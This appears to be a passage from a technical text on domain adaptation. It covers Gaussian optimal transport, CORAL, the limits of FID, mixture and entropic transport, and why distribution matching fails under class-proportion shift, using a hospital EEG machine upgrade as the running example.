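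With two or more features the barrier can disappear. If the standardised source features are independent Gaussians, any rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. A half turn reverses two features at once, and every rotation on the way there also gives an MMD of zero. Descent can therefore stop at any of these rotations, most of which mix the two features.

Restricting the map to positive scale factors, with no mixing between features, rules out reflections and rotations. This is safe if the hospital knows that a higher reading on one machine corresponds to a higher reading on the other. A characteristic kernel with a narrow enough bandwidth can distinguish a skewed distribution from its mirror image. The polynomial kernel of degree two can't, because reflecting a feature about its mean preserves its mean and variance. Recording a few patients on both machines gives more direct evidence,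 since the correct map must bring each patient's two recordings together.

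## Gaussian optimal transport: the closed-form map and what means and covariances miss

Optimal transport measures the distance between two distributions by the least movement that turns one into the other. Finding this usually takes a lot of computation, but for two Gaussians, exact formulas give the distance and the map that achieves it from the means and covariances alone. Gaussian optimal transport applies these formulas to any data. A hospital can compute a correction for its new EEG machine in one step, without choosing the starting point, step size and kernel bandwidth that gradient descent on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires. But the formula gives a distance of zero for any two datasets with equal means and covariances, even if they differ in other ways.

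### The least movement between two distributions

Suppose version 1 of the machine produced the readings 0 and 10, and version 2 produced 12 and 22. Pairing 0 with 12 and 10 with 22 moves each reading by 12, so the average squared distance is 144. Pairing 0 with 22 and 10 with 12 moves the second reading by only 2 but the first by 22, which raises the average squared distance to 244. Optimal transport uses the first pairing because its average squared distance is smaller.

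For whole distributions, a coupling takes the place of the pairing. A coupling is a joint distribution of a source reading $x$ and a target reading $z$ whose marginals are the source distribution $P$ and the target distribution $Q$. The 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$ comes from the coupling with the smallest average squared distance:

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\inf_{\text{couplings}}\ \mathbb E\,\|x-z\|^2 .$$

If $P$ has a density, the best coupling sends each source reading to a single destination, so it defines a map, as Delon and Desolneux (2019) explain in *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models*. With one feature, this map keeps the readings in order and sends each source percentile to the same target percentile, such as the source median to the target median.

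Many other maps also turn $P$ into $Q$. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, defend choosing the map that takes the least effort, because they consider least effort a sound principle that often occurs in nature. A redesigned amplifier may not follow that principle, so the hospital needs its own reasons to think that the map with the least movement is the right correction.

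### The Gaussian distance and map

Write $\mu_S,\Sigma_S$ and $\mu_T,\Sigma_T$ for the means and covariances of source and target. Expanding the average squared distance gives

$$\mathbb E\,\|x-z\|^2=\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_S)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T)-2\operatorname{tr}(C),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $C$ is the covariance between $x$ and $z$. The coupling affects only the last term. The least movement therefore comes from making each feature covary as strongly as possible with the same feature on the other machine, summed over all features.

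With one feature, the covariance cannot exceed $\sigma_S\sigma_T$, its value at a correlation of 1. Substituting that value gives the distance, and the map is the straight line that produces it:

$$W_2^2=(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2+(\sigma_S-\sigma_T)^2,\qquad T(x)=\mu_T+\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_S}(x-\mu_S).$$

In the earlier invented example, version 2 reports $2L+10$ for a true amplitude $L$. If version 1 readings have mean 50 and standard deviation 15, version 2 readings have mean 110 and standard deviation 30. The map is $110+2(x-50)=2x+10$, which is correct, and its inverse $(z-10)/2$ converts version 2 readings to the version 1 scale for the old model. The slope $\sigma_T/\sigma_S$ is always positive, so the formula can't produce the mirror-image map that would be correct if the new machine had the opposite polarity.

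With several features the formulas become

$$W_2^2=\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_T-2\big(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

$$T(x)=\mu_T+A(x-\mu_S),\qquad A=\Sigma_S^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_S^{-1/2}.$$

Dowson and Landau derived the distance in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions* (1982), and Knott and Smith treated the map in 1984. The square root $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is $\Sigma$. The principal axes of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions along which data with covariance $\Sigma$ are uncorrelated. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ scales data along each axis by the standard deviation that $\Sigma$ gives for that axis.

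The factors of $A$ act from right to left. The first, $\Sigma_S^{-1/2}$, whitens the source, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no correlation remains. The middle factor stretches the whitened data until their covariance is $\Sigma_S^{1/2}\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{1/2}$. The last factor cancels the $\Sigma_S^{1/2}$ on each side and leaves $\Sigma_T$. Because the first and last factors are the same, $A$ is symmetric, and its eigenvalues are positive, so it stretches or shrinks the data along perpendicular axes without rotation or reflection.

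When both covariances are diagonal, $A$ multiplies each feature by the ratio of its target standard deviation to its source standard deviation. To convert target recordings for an existing model, the hospital swaps the subscripts S and T, which gives the inverse map $\mu_S+A^{-1}(z-\mu_T)$.

### When the formula is exact

Suppose the true change of measurement is $x\mapsto Bx+c$, where $B$ is symmetric positive definite (symmetric with positive eigenvalues). The target covariance is then $B\Sigma_SB$, and

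$$\Sigma_S^{1/2}\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{1/2}=\big(\Sigma_S^{1/2}B\,\Sigma_S^{1/2}\big)^2 .$$

The matrix inside the brackets is also symmetric positive definite, so it is the square root used in the formula. The outer factors of $A$ cancel the two copies of $\Sigma_S^{1/2}$, leaving $A=B$. The means then determine $c$.

This argument holds even if the data are not Gaussian. The readings can be skewed, or form separate clusters for healthy patients and patients with seizures, and the formula still recovers the change exactly. Flamary and colleagues state the result for any two distributions with finite variances and positive definite covariances. They attribute most of the proof to Dowson and Landau, who showed that the Gaussian formula is a lower bound on the distance between any two distributions with the given means and covariances.

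The result requires the same population on both machines, since a change in the mix of patients would also change the means and covariances. It also requires each true value to produce exactly one new reading, with no added noise. Flamary and colleagues leave additive noise to future work.

For an EEG machine, the condition on $B$ holds if each channel has its own positive gain and offset, because $B$ is then diagonal. It also holds for moderate cross-talk of equal strength in both directions. Suppose two channels have variances 1 and 4 on version 1, with no correlation, and each channel on version 2 picks up half of the other's signal. Then

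$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_T=\begin{pmatrix}2&2.5\\2.5&4.25\end{pmatrix},$$

and the formula returns $B$. If the second channel leaks into the first but not the reverse, the true matrix has rows $(1,\,0.5)$ and $(0,\,1)$ and is no longer symmetric. The formula returns rows $(1.18,\,0.39)$ and $(0.39,\,0.98)$, which spread the leak over both directions. The covariance is still a perfect match, but the map is only approximately right.

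### Correlation alignment

Correlation alignment, or CORAL, also matches covariances but with a different map. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, look for the linear transformation of the source that minimises the sum of squared differences between its covariance entries and the target's. They first standardise each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then whiten the source and give it the target covariance directly:

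$$x\mapsto\Sigma_T^{1/2}\,\Sigma_S^{-1/2}\,x .$$

When the source covariance is invertible, every matrix that turns $\Sigma_S$ into $\Sigma_T$ has the form $\Sigma_T^{1/2}Q\,\Sigma_S^{-1/2}$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. CORAL sets $Q$ to the identity, while Gaussian optimal transport chooses the $Q$ that makes the product symmetric positive definite. The covariances contain no information about which $Q$ is correct. The two methods agree when the covariances have the same principal axes, as two diagonal matrices do.

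In the equal cross-talk example, CORAL's formula (without the initial standardisation) gives a matrix with rows $(1.15,\,0.41)$ and $(0.82,\,0.95)$ instead of $B$. The table compares the methods by the root-mean-square error (rMSE) per feature between the mapped source readings and what version 2 would have reported for the same patients.

| True change | no correction | Gaussian optimal transport | CORAL formula |
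|---|---|---|---|
| equal cross-talk | 0.79 | 0 | 0.29 |
| leak in one direction | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| leads swapped, one reversed | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

In the second row, Gaussian optimal transport halves the error even though its condition does not hold. In the third row, the shift is a rotation, which neither method corrects.

CORAL normally maps source to target and trains a new classifier on the result. Sun and colleagues found that mapping target to source performed worse, possibly because a classifier trained on mapped source data learns from both the source labels and the structure of the target. A hospital that must keep its old model can't get this benefit unless the model is a linear classifier, in which case the analyst can transform the weights instead of the data.

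*Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) turns the same idea into a training loss for a neural network's internal features. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives the loss as $\|\Sigma_S-\Sigma_T\|_F^2/4d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. Like MMD, this loss must be combined with the label loss to keep the features from collapsing to constants. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL captures only second-order statistics and may not preserve higher-order structure.

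### Estimating the map from samples

In practice, the analyst replaces the true means and covariances with sample estimates. Flamary and colleagues bound the resulting error in the map. With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples, let $n$ be the smaller number and $\hat T$ the estimated map. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}-1/n_S$,

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat T(x)-T(x)\|\le \kappa\,\sqrt{r_S}\;\max\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{r_S}{n_S}},\ \sqrt{\frac{r_T}{n_T}},\ \sqrt{\frac tn},\ \frac tn\right),$$

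where $\kappa$ is a constant. The effective rank $r$ is the trace of the covariance divided by its largest eigenvalue. It equals $d$ when all directions vary equally, and is smaller when a few directions dominate. The proof assumes distributions without heavy tails, variances that stay between fixed limits in every direction, and at least as many source examples as features.

The error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as much data halves it. For optimal transport without the affine restriction, Flamary and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the error with ten features takes about 1,000 times as much data. They call their own rate dimension-free. Its exponent doesn't depend on the number of features, but the effective ranks still grow with that number under their assumptions. If all directions vary equally, the bound on the error per feature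 is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so keeping it constant requires the number of recordings to grow in proportion to the number of features.

They also bound the loss of an old model on corrected target data. This loss exceeds the model's loss on the source by at most the product of four quantities: the error in the map, the largest stretch in the inverse map, and one sensitivity constant each for the model and the loss function. The bound assumes that the change of measurement doesn't affect the labels or the population.

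In their experiment with handwritten digits, the source images were sharp, the target images had motion blur, and each image had 784 pixels. With fewer than 784 images from each domain, the general formula estimated the map poorly. From about 1,000 images onwards, the error fell at the predicted rate, and a network trained on sharp digits classified the corrected images about as well as one trained on blurred digits.

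The formula fails when there are fewer recordings than features, because the estimated covariance is singular. Suppose the hospital measures 200 EEG features and has one recording from each of the first 50 patients on version 2. The estimated target covariance has rank at most 49, so at least 151 directions appear to have no variance. A target-to-source map would divide by the standard deviation in those directions, which is zero. Delon and Desolneux note that the distance still exists for singular covariances, but that the optimal coupling usually no longer defines a map.

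The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to each covariance. Flamary and colleagues replace $\hat\Sigma$ with $(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma+\alpha I$ and use $\alpha=10^{-6}$ for the digits. If a direction has variance 1 in the source and none in the target sample, the target-to-source map then multiplies it by 1,000, magnifying any variation that a new patient shows there. CORAL adds the whole identity matrix, which reduces the factor to $\sqrt2$. This is much safer, but it weakens corrections that the data support. For instance, where the true variances are 1 and 4, the factor becomes $\sqrt{5/2}=1.58$ instead of 2. Sun and colleagues had 795 source examples with 4,096 features in one of their tasks, so they could not have inverted the source covariance without a step like this.

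Prior knowledge can reduce the number of quantities to estimate. A location-scale map needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each feature. For raw signals whose statistics stay constant over time, Flamary and colleagues show that $A$ becomes a filter that multiplies each frequency by the ratio of its standard deviations in target and source. In the digit experiment, a two-dimensional version of this filter was already close to the true blur with 10 images. Using a filter also reduces the computation from order $(n_S+n_T)d^2+d^3$ to $(n_S+n_T)\,d\log d$. The filter can correct for an EEG amplifier that weakens high frequencies, but not for a time delay, because a delay leaves the variance at every frequency unchanged.

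### A rotation

Suppose the features are voltages at two electrodes, uncorrelated and with variances 1 and 4. During the installation of version 2, a technician swaps the two leads and reverses one of them. The true change is

$$\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}\mapsto\begin{pmatrix}-b\\a\end{pmatrix},$$

a rotation by 90 degrees, and the target covariance is diag(4, 1). Both covariances are diagonal, so $A$ contains the ratios of standard deviations:

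$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

This gives the source the target covariance, since $2^2\times1=4$ and $(1/2)^2\times4=1$. But it sends the reading $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$, when the correct result is $(0,1)$. The map doubles the first channel and halves the second instead of swapping them. The mapped readings have the same average error as the uncorrected ones (third row of the table).

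The error arises because optimal transport minimizes the average squared movement, which is 2 under $A$ and 10 under the true rotation. Minimizing movement tends to keep each feature correlated with its original value, but the rotation leaves each channel uncorrelated with its original value. Swapping the leads without reversing either one causes the same failure, because the swap matrix is symmetric but has an eigenvalue of −1.

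More data do not help. If the voltages are Gaussian, MMD does not help either, because the two maps then produce identical distributions. If the first channel is skewed and the second is symmetric, MMD with a Gaussian kernel can distinguish the maps, because only the rotation moves the skewness to the other channel, but the Gaussian distance is still zero for both.

### A nonlinear change

For the second failure, let a single source feature be standard normal and let version 2 report $e^x$. The target then has mean $e^{1/2}=1.65$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{e(e-1)}=2.16$, so the formula gives

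$$T(x)=1.65+2.16x .$$

| Source reading $x$ | true version 2 reading $e^x$ | Gaussian map $T(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | −2.67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 5.97 |
| 3 | 20.09 | 8.13 |

About 22% of source readings become negative, although version 2 can't produce a negative reading. The rMSE is 1.49, and even the best straight line would have an rMSE of 1.40, so most of the error comes from using a straight line at all.

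The inverse map, $(z-1.65)/2.16$, never gives a corrected reading below −0.76, because version 2 readings are always positive. If the old model flags patients below −1, it will never flag anyone on the new machine. At the high end, a patient whose true value is 3 gets a corrected value of 8.5.

Full optimal transport recovers the true change exactly here, because with one feature it matches percentiles and $e^x$ is increasing. The Gaussian formula fails because it uses only the means and variances of the two distributions. The Gaussian distance does not reveal the failure, since it is zero after the correction. MMD with a Gaussian kernel would stay above zero, because the corrected readings are still skewed and the source readings are not. Checking a Gaussian correction with such a kernel, or with histograms, would reveal this failure but not the rotation of Gaussian data.

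### Different distributions at zero distance

In the previous section, a distribution that gives +1 or −1 with equal probability had an MMD of 0.21 from a standard Gaussian. The Gaussian distance between the two is zero because their means and variances agree. Delon and Desolneux use the same pair as an example and give the true optimal map, which sends every positive Gaussian value to +1 and every negative one to −1. The true 2-Wasserstein distance is therefore $\sqrt{2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}}=0.64$.

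Chen (2026) proves in *What FID Hides* that for any distribution with finite variances that are not all zero, a different distribution has the same mean and covariance. If the original distribution is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with that mean and covariance is one example.

A dispute over how to score image generators showed why this matters in practice. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. The classification network Inception-v3 turns each image into 2,048 features, and the FID is the squared Gaussian distance between the two sets of features. Lower scores are better. Fréchet distance is another name for the 2-Wasserstein distance, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes the FID as a convenient Gaussian proxy for a Wasserstein distance between features.

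Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, object to both FID's features and its distance. They first compare a two-dimensional Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians. The *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) places the four centres at distance $\lambda$ from the origin along the axes and gives each component a variance of $\sigma^2-\lambda^2/2$ in every direction. As $\lambda$ grows, the components separate and narrow, but the overall covariance stays at $\sigma^2I$. The Gaussian distance stayed at zero, while their MMD score rose from 0 to 244.9.

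They then show that real Inception features are far from Gaussian. Three statistical tests on the features of 30,000 photographs all reject normality, one of them by 19,023 standard deviations. They say that the distance formula is strictly valid only for two Gaussians, but by the exactness result it also gives the true distance when a symmetric positive definite affine map connects the two distributions. However, there is no particular reason to expect such a map between real and generated images.

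Their proposed replacement, CMMD, takes features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, and compares them by squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel. To test it against human judgment, they generated images from 1,633 prompts with the full Muse model and with a version stopped early. Three people rated each pair of images.

| | full model | stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
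| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID gave a better score to the model that raters judged worse, while CMMD's ranking matched theirs. In another test, the researchers damaged images by replacing a fifth of the codes that a decoder uses to build them. FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. FID also needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable estimate, while CMMD gave consistent values with far fewer. For 30,000 images, computing the Gaussian distance took about 7 seconds, and computing MMD took about 0.07 seconds.

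These results do not show that MMD is the better distance for ranking images, because CMMD also changed the features, as *TRIG* (2026) points out. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is the squared MMD on Inception features with a polynomial kernel of degree three, ranked the models in the same wrong order as FID. This suggests that the features matter a great deal. The published tests do not include the Gaussian distance on CLIP features, a comparison that would have separated the effects of the two changes.

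The bandwidth of CMMD supports the same conclusion. The supplement describes the CLIP feature vectors as having length 1, so the squared distance between any two images is at most 4. With a bandwidth of 10, their similarity under the kernel is at least $e^{-0.02}\approx 0.98$. In the expansion of the kernel, the squared difference in means has a weight of about $1/100$, and the squared difference in second moments has a weight of about $1/20{,}000$. CMMD therefore mostly compares average CLIP features, and its agreement with the raters depends little on the Gaussian kernel's ability to detect higher moments.

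Chen's experiment is more direct evidence against the Gaussian distance, because it keeps the features the same. Chen started from random noise and adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of real photographs. The results still look like noise, but their FID is 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. A test that combines Gaussian kernels at two bandwidths with a comparison of nearest neighbours easily separated the noise from the photographs.

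The FID also depends strongly on sample size, as the score of 58.6 for real photographs shows. Two sets from the same distribution should have an FID of zero, but errors in the estimated covariances raise it. In another of Chen's experiments, the FID between two sets of real images was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each and 1.99 with 25,000. This bias can differ between models and so reverse their ranking. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an example in which 50,000 samples consistently give the wrong ranking, even though the features are exactly Gaussian.

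MMD scores also have weaknesses. KID is zero for any two distributions whose first three moments match. Chen also found that with 100 features and 100 examples, KID had less than a 25% chance of detecting a uniform shrinkage of 5% to 25%. With many features, a change in spread raises the similarity within one dataset and lowers it within the other, and these two effects largely cancel in the MMD. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) adds that KID's users must choose the kernel and its settings with care. For medical images, *M3-Score* (2026) notes that Inception and CLIP both learned from natural images, so their features may not reflect what matters to a clinician.

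FID remains the standard score despite these criticisms. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, recommend keeping it but reporting an error bar over several training runs. They found that retraining the same model with a different random seed changes the FID 3.2 times as much as generating new images from a fixed model.

### Gaussian mixtures

A mixture of Gaussians can describe clusters and skewed distributions that a single Gaussian can't. Delon and Desolneux fit a mixture to each dataset and allow only couplings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures. If the source has components $P_k$ with proportions $\pi_k$ and the target has components $Q_l$ with proportions $\rho_l$, the problem reduces to

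$$MW_2^2=\min_{w}\sum_{k,l}w_{kl}\,W_2^2(P_k,Q_l),$$

where the weights $w_{kl}\ge0$ sum to $\pi_k$ over $l$ and to $\rho_l$ over $k$. The weight $w_{kl}$ is the share of all readings that move from component $k$ to component $l$, and each such group moves by its own Gaussian map.

In the previous section's example, healthy patients cluster around 0 and patients with seizures around 10, with equal numbers and a variance of 1 in each cluster. Suppose version 2 instead leaves the low cluster unchanged and shifts the high cluster to 30. A single Gaussian map then has a slope of 2.95. It puts the two centres almost in the right places but nearly triples the spread within each group, so a healthy patient's reading of −2 becomes −5.6. The mixture method recovers both shifts because it pairs low with low and high with high, which gives an average squared distance of 200, compared with 500 for the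 reverse pairing.

The result is a coupling, which still has to be turned into a map. When the source and target proportions differ, some component has to split between two destinations. In one of the paper's examples, the source proportions are 0.3 and 0.7 and the target proportions are 0.6 and 0.4, so the larger source component splits. The analyst can send each reading to the average of its possible destinations, but the corrected data may then have the wrong distribution. Delon and Desolneux give the extreme case of a single Gaussian at 0 and a target with equal clusters at $-a$ and $a$. Each reading's average destination is its starting point, so the map leaves the data unchanged. Choosing a destination at random reproduces the target distribution, but two patients with identical recordings could then receive different corrected values.

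The computation is modest. With ten components on each side, the number that Delon and Desolneux generally use, it requires 100 Gaussian distances and a small linear program. At most 19 pairs of components need a positive weight. Estimation is more demanding. With 200 features, each covariance has 20,100 distinct entries, so ten components have 201,000, and each component's entries are estimated from only part of the data. The analyst must also choose the number of components. Two different distributions that lead to the same fitted mixture still have a distance of zero.

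### Entropic transport

Entropic transport works directly on the samples and does not assume any shape for the distributions. Cuturi introduced the method to machine learning in *Sinkhorn Distances* (2013), and Flamary and colleagues credit it with making optimal transport practical for large datasets. It minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\|x-z\|^2+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{coupling}\,\|\,P\times Q\big),$$

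where the second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the coupling is from pairing readings independently. The algorithm starts with a table of the values $e^{-\|x_i-z_j\|^2/\varepsilon}$ for all pairs of recordings. It then rescales the rows and the columns in turn until their totals match the two datasets. For 10,000 recordings from each machine, the table has 100 million entries.

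The extra term also blurs the correction. If source and target are both standard Gaussians, no correction is needed. But with $\varepsilon=1$ the best coupling has a correlation of 0.78, so sending each reading to its average destination multiplies it by 0.78 and pulls unusual patients towards the mean. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the factor is 0.975, but small values of $\varepsilon$ need many more iterations. The coupling also covers only the recordings in the two samples, so correcting a new patient's recordings requires interpolation.

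Both remedies can fit the exponential change that a single Gaussian map cannot, but they still minimize movement, so they cannot undo the swapped leads when the voltages are Gaussian. They also must map the whole source distribution onto the whole target distribution, even when the two machines have recorded different kinds of patients.

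## When source and target contain different mixtures of cases

If one machine recorded a larger share of patients with seizures than the other, the overall feature distributions should still differ after a correct conversion. The map that minimizes maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or Gaussian distance is therefore wrong. McCarter notes that methods for combining datasets in genomics, proteomics and neuroscience are often designed to make feature distributions similar, and calls this "dangerous" when the datasets also differ in a variable that scientists want to study or predict.

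### Two groups in different proportions

One of McCarter's simulations has a single feature and two groups. Readings follow $N(5,1)$ in the first group and $N(0,4)$ in the second (the second number is the variance). The first group makes up 25% of the source and 75% of the target. The simulation also changes the measurement, but the problem is easiest to see without that change. Suppose the first group are patients with seizures, the second are healthy, and version 2 of the EEG machine reports exactly what version 1 would have. The correct map is then the identity, $g(x)=x$.

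The source mean is $0.25\times5=1.25$ and the target mean is $0.75\times5=3.75$. Each variance is the average variance within the groups plus a term for the distance between them:

$$\sigma_S^2=0.25(1)+0.75(4)+0.25(0.75)(5^2)=7.94,\qquad \sigma_T^2=0.75(1)+0.25(4)+0.75(0.25)(5^2)=6.44.$$

Gaussian transport from target to source is therefore

$$g(x)=1.25+\sqrt{\frac{7.94}{6.44}}\,(x-3.75)=1.25+1.11\,(x-3.75).$$

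The correction moves the average seizure reading from 5 to 2.64 and the average healthy reading from 0 to −2.91. The corrected target has the same mean and variance as the source, as intended, but the rMSE rises from 0 to 2.52.

Most of this error is a constant offset. If the share of patients with seizures is $\pi_S$ in the source and $\pi_T$ in the target, and the two groups have means $m_1$ and $m_0$, matching the overall means shifts the readings by an average of

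$$(\pi_S-\pi_T)(m_1-m_0)=(0.25-0.75)\times5=-2.5 .$$

The offset is largest for features that separate the groups well, which are also the most useful features for diagnosis.

Suppose the old model flags readings above 3.5, the threshold that makes the fewest errors on the source. It misclassifies 4.7% of source patients and, without correction of their readings, 6.0% of target patients. After the Gaussian correction, it misclassifies 59% of target patients and misses 78% of those with seizures.

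The same problem remains when the machine has changed. If version 2 reports $2L+10$ for a true amplitude $L$, as in the earlier example, the formula removes the gain and offset and then adds the same error as before. The correction brings the readings closer to the truth, reducing the rMSE from 14 to 2.5, but it raises the old model's error rate from 24% to 59%. Without the correction, the model flags nearly everyone, which happens to be right for three quarters of these patients.

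### Why a better MMD optimiser does not help

Matching only means and variances is not the cause of this failure. The mean embedding of a mixture is the weighted average of its groups' embeddings, so under the correct map

$$\bar\phi_S-\bar\phi_T=(\pi_S-\pi_T)(\bar\phi_1-\bar\phi_0),\qquad \mathrm{MMD}=|\pi_S-\pi_T|\;\mathrm{MMD}(\text{group 1},\text{group 0}).$$

The MMD of the correct map is positive whenever the proportions differ and the kernel distinguishes the groups. In the example, it is 0.49 with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 3, which is close to the median distance between points. At the correct map, which is the identity, the squared MMD has a slope of 0.117 with respect to the offset, so the correct map is not a local minimum and gradient descent that starts there moves away from it.

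The table compares the identity with four other maps. Subtracting 3.2 is approximately the best pure shift. The percentile map is full optimal transport.

| Map | 5 becomes | 0 becomes | squared MMD | old model's error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity (correct) | 5 | 0 | 0.244 | 6% |
| Gaussian transport | 2.6 | −2.9 | 0.051 | 59% |
| $x-3.2$ | 1.8 | −3.2 | 0.039 | 72% |
| $5-x$ | 0 | 5 | 0.024 | 94% |
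| percentile map | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0 | 49% |

The identity has the highest MMD and the lowest error. The map $5-x$ has a low MMD because it moves the target's majority, patients with seizures, onto the source's majority, healthy patients. Requiring a positive slope excludes that map but none of the other wrong ones. Random restarts and shrinking bandwidths help gradient descent reach a lower MMD, but here that can make the correction much worse. More data doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong map more precise.

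### A lower bound from class proportions

No map that makes the two distributions identical can avoid this problem, however complex it is. If the features have the same distribution in source and target, any classifier predicts seizures equally often in both. Call that frequency $q$. The difference between $q$ and the true share of seizures equals the rate of false alarms minus the rate of misses, so it can't exceed the total error rate. The source error is therefore at least $|q-0.25|$ and the target error at least $|q-0.75|$. Whatever the value of $q$,

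$$R_S+R_T\ \ge\ |q-0.25|+|q-0.75|\ \ge\ 0.5 .$$

A classifier with 4.7% error on the source must then have at least 45.3% error on the target. The percentile map, which matches the distributions exactly, gives 49% error. Training a new model on the matched data does not help, because the argument holds for every classifier. With more than two classes, the lower bound is half the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions.

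When matching is imperfect, the two frequencies of positive predictions can differ by at most the total variation distance between the feature distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any set of readings. The lower bound on the sum of the two error rates becomes $|\pi_S-\pi_T|$ minus that distance. For the uncorrected data in the example, the distance is 0.46, so the bound is 0.04 and the old model's error rates can sum to 0.11. As a correction reduces the distance to zero, the bound rises to 0.5. Gaussian transport leaves some distance between the distributions, so its bound is below 0.5, but its error rates sum to 0.63 anyway.

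Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general bound in terms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, and lies between 0 and 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms. Its square root, $d_{JS}$, satisfies the triangle inequality. The theorem has four premises:

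- There are two classes, and the features determine the label exactly in each domain.
- The prediction $\hat Y$ depends on the original features only through the transformed features $Z$.
- The same classifier acts on $Z$ in both domains.
- The label distributions are at least as far apart as the distributions of $Z$.

The proof starts from the triangle inequality,

$$d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)\le d_{JS}(Y_S,\hat Y_S)+d_{JS}(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T)+d_{JS}(\hat Y_T,Y_T).$$

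The middle term is at most $d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)$, because applying one function to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. The outer terms are at most $\sqrt{R_S}$ and $\sqrt{R_T}$. Since $(\sqrt{R_S}+\sqrt{R_T})^2\le2(R_S+R_T)$, it follows that

$$R_S+R_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2 .$$

A corollary allows a different transformation in each domain, so it covers a map applied only to the target. When labels are split 25/75 in one domain and 75/25 in the other, and matching is perfect, the bound is 0.094, far below the 0.5 from the simple argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses a bound of the same kind to conclude that algorithms which learn invariant features and minimise source error are "fundamentally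 flawed" when label distributions differ.

Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer digit recognition between three image collections. These networks learn features that a second network cannot use to distinguish source from target. Accuracy on the target rose in fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually declined, even though accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This decline fits the theory, because the collections have different digit frequencies. But the digits also look different in each collection, so the main experiment does not isolate the effect of class proportions. Additional experiments with artificially unbalanced data showed a similar pattern.

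### The upper bound and its unobserved term

Researchers often justify matching with an upper bound on target error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a class $\mathcal H$ of two-way classifiers and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

$$R_T(h)\ \le\ R_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2n)+\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\lambda .$$

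The source error $R_S(h)$ can be estimated from labelled source data. The quantity $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is the largest difference between the domains in how often two classifiers from $\mathcal H$ disagree, and the hat marks its estimate from unlabelled samples. The square-root term accounts for the error of that estimate, with $n$ unlabelled examples from each domain. Here $v$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of $\mathcal H$, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. A single threshold has $v=1$, but with 1,000 recordings from each machine and $\delta=0.05$ the square-root term is still about 0.55. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding adaptation than for predicting an error rate.

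The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest combined error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can achieve on the two domains:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big(R_S(h)+R_T(h)\big).$$

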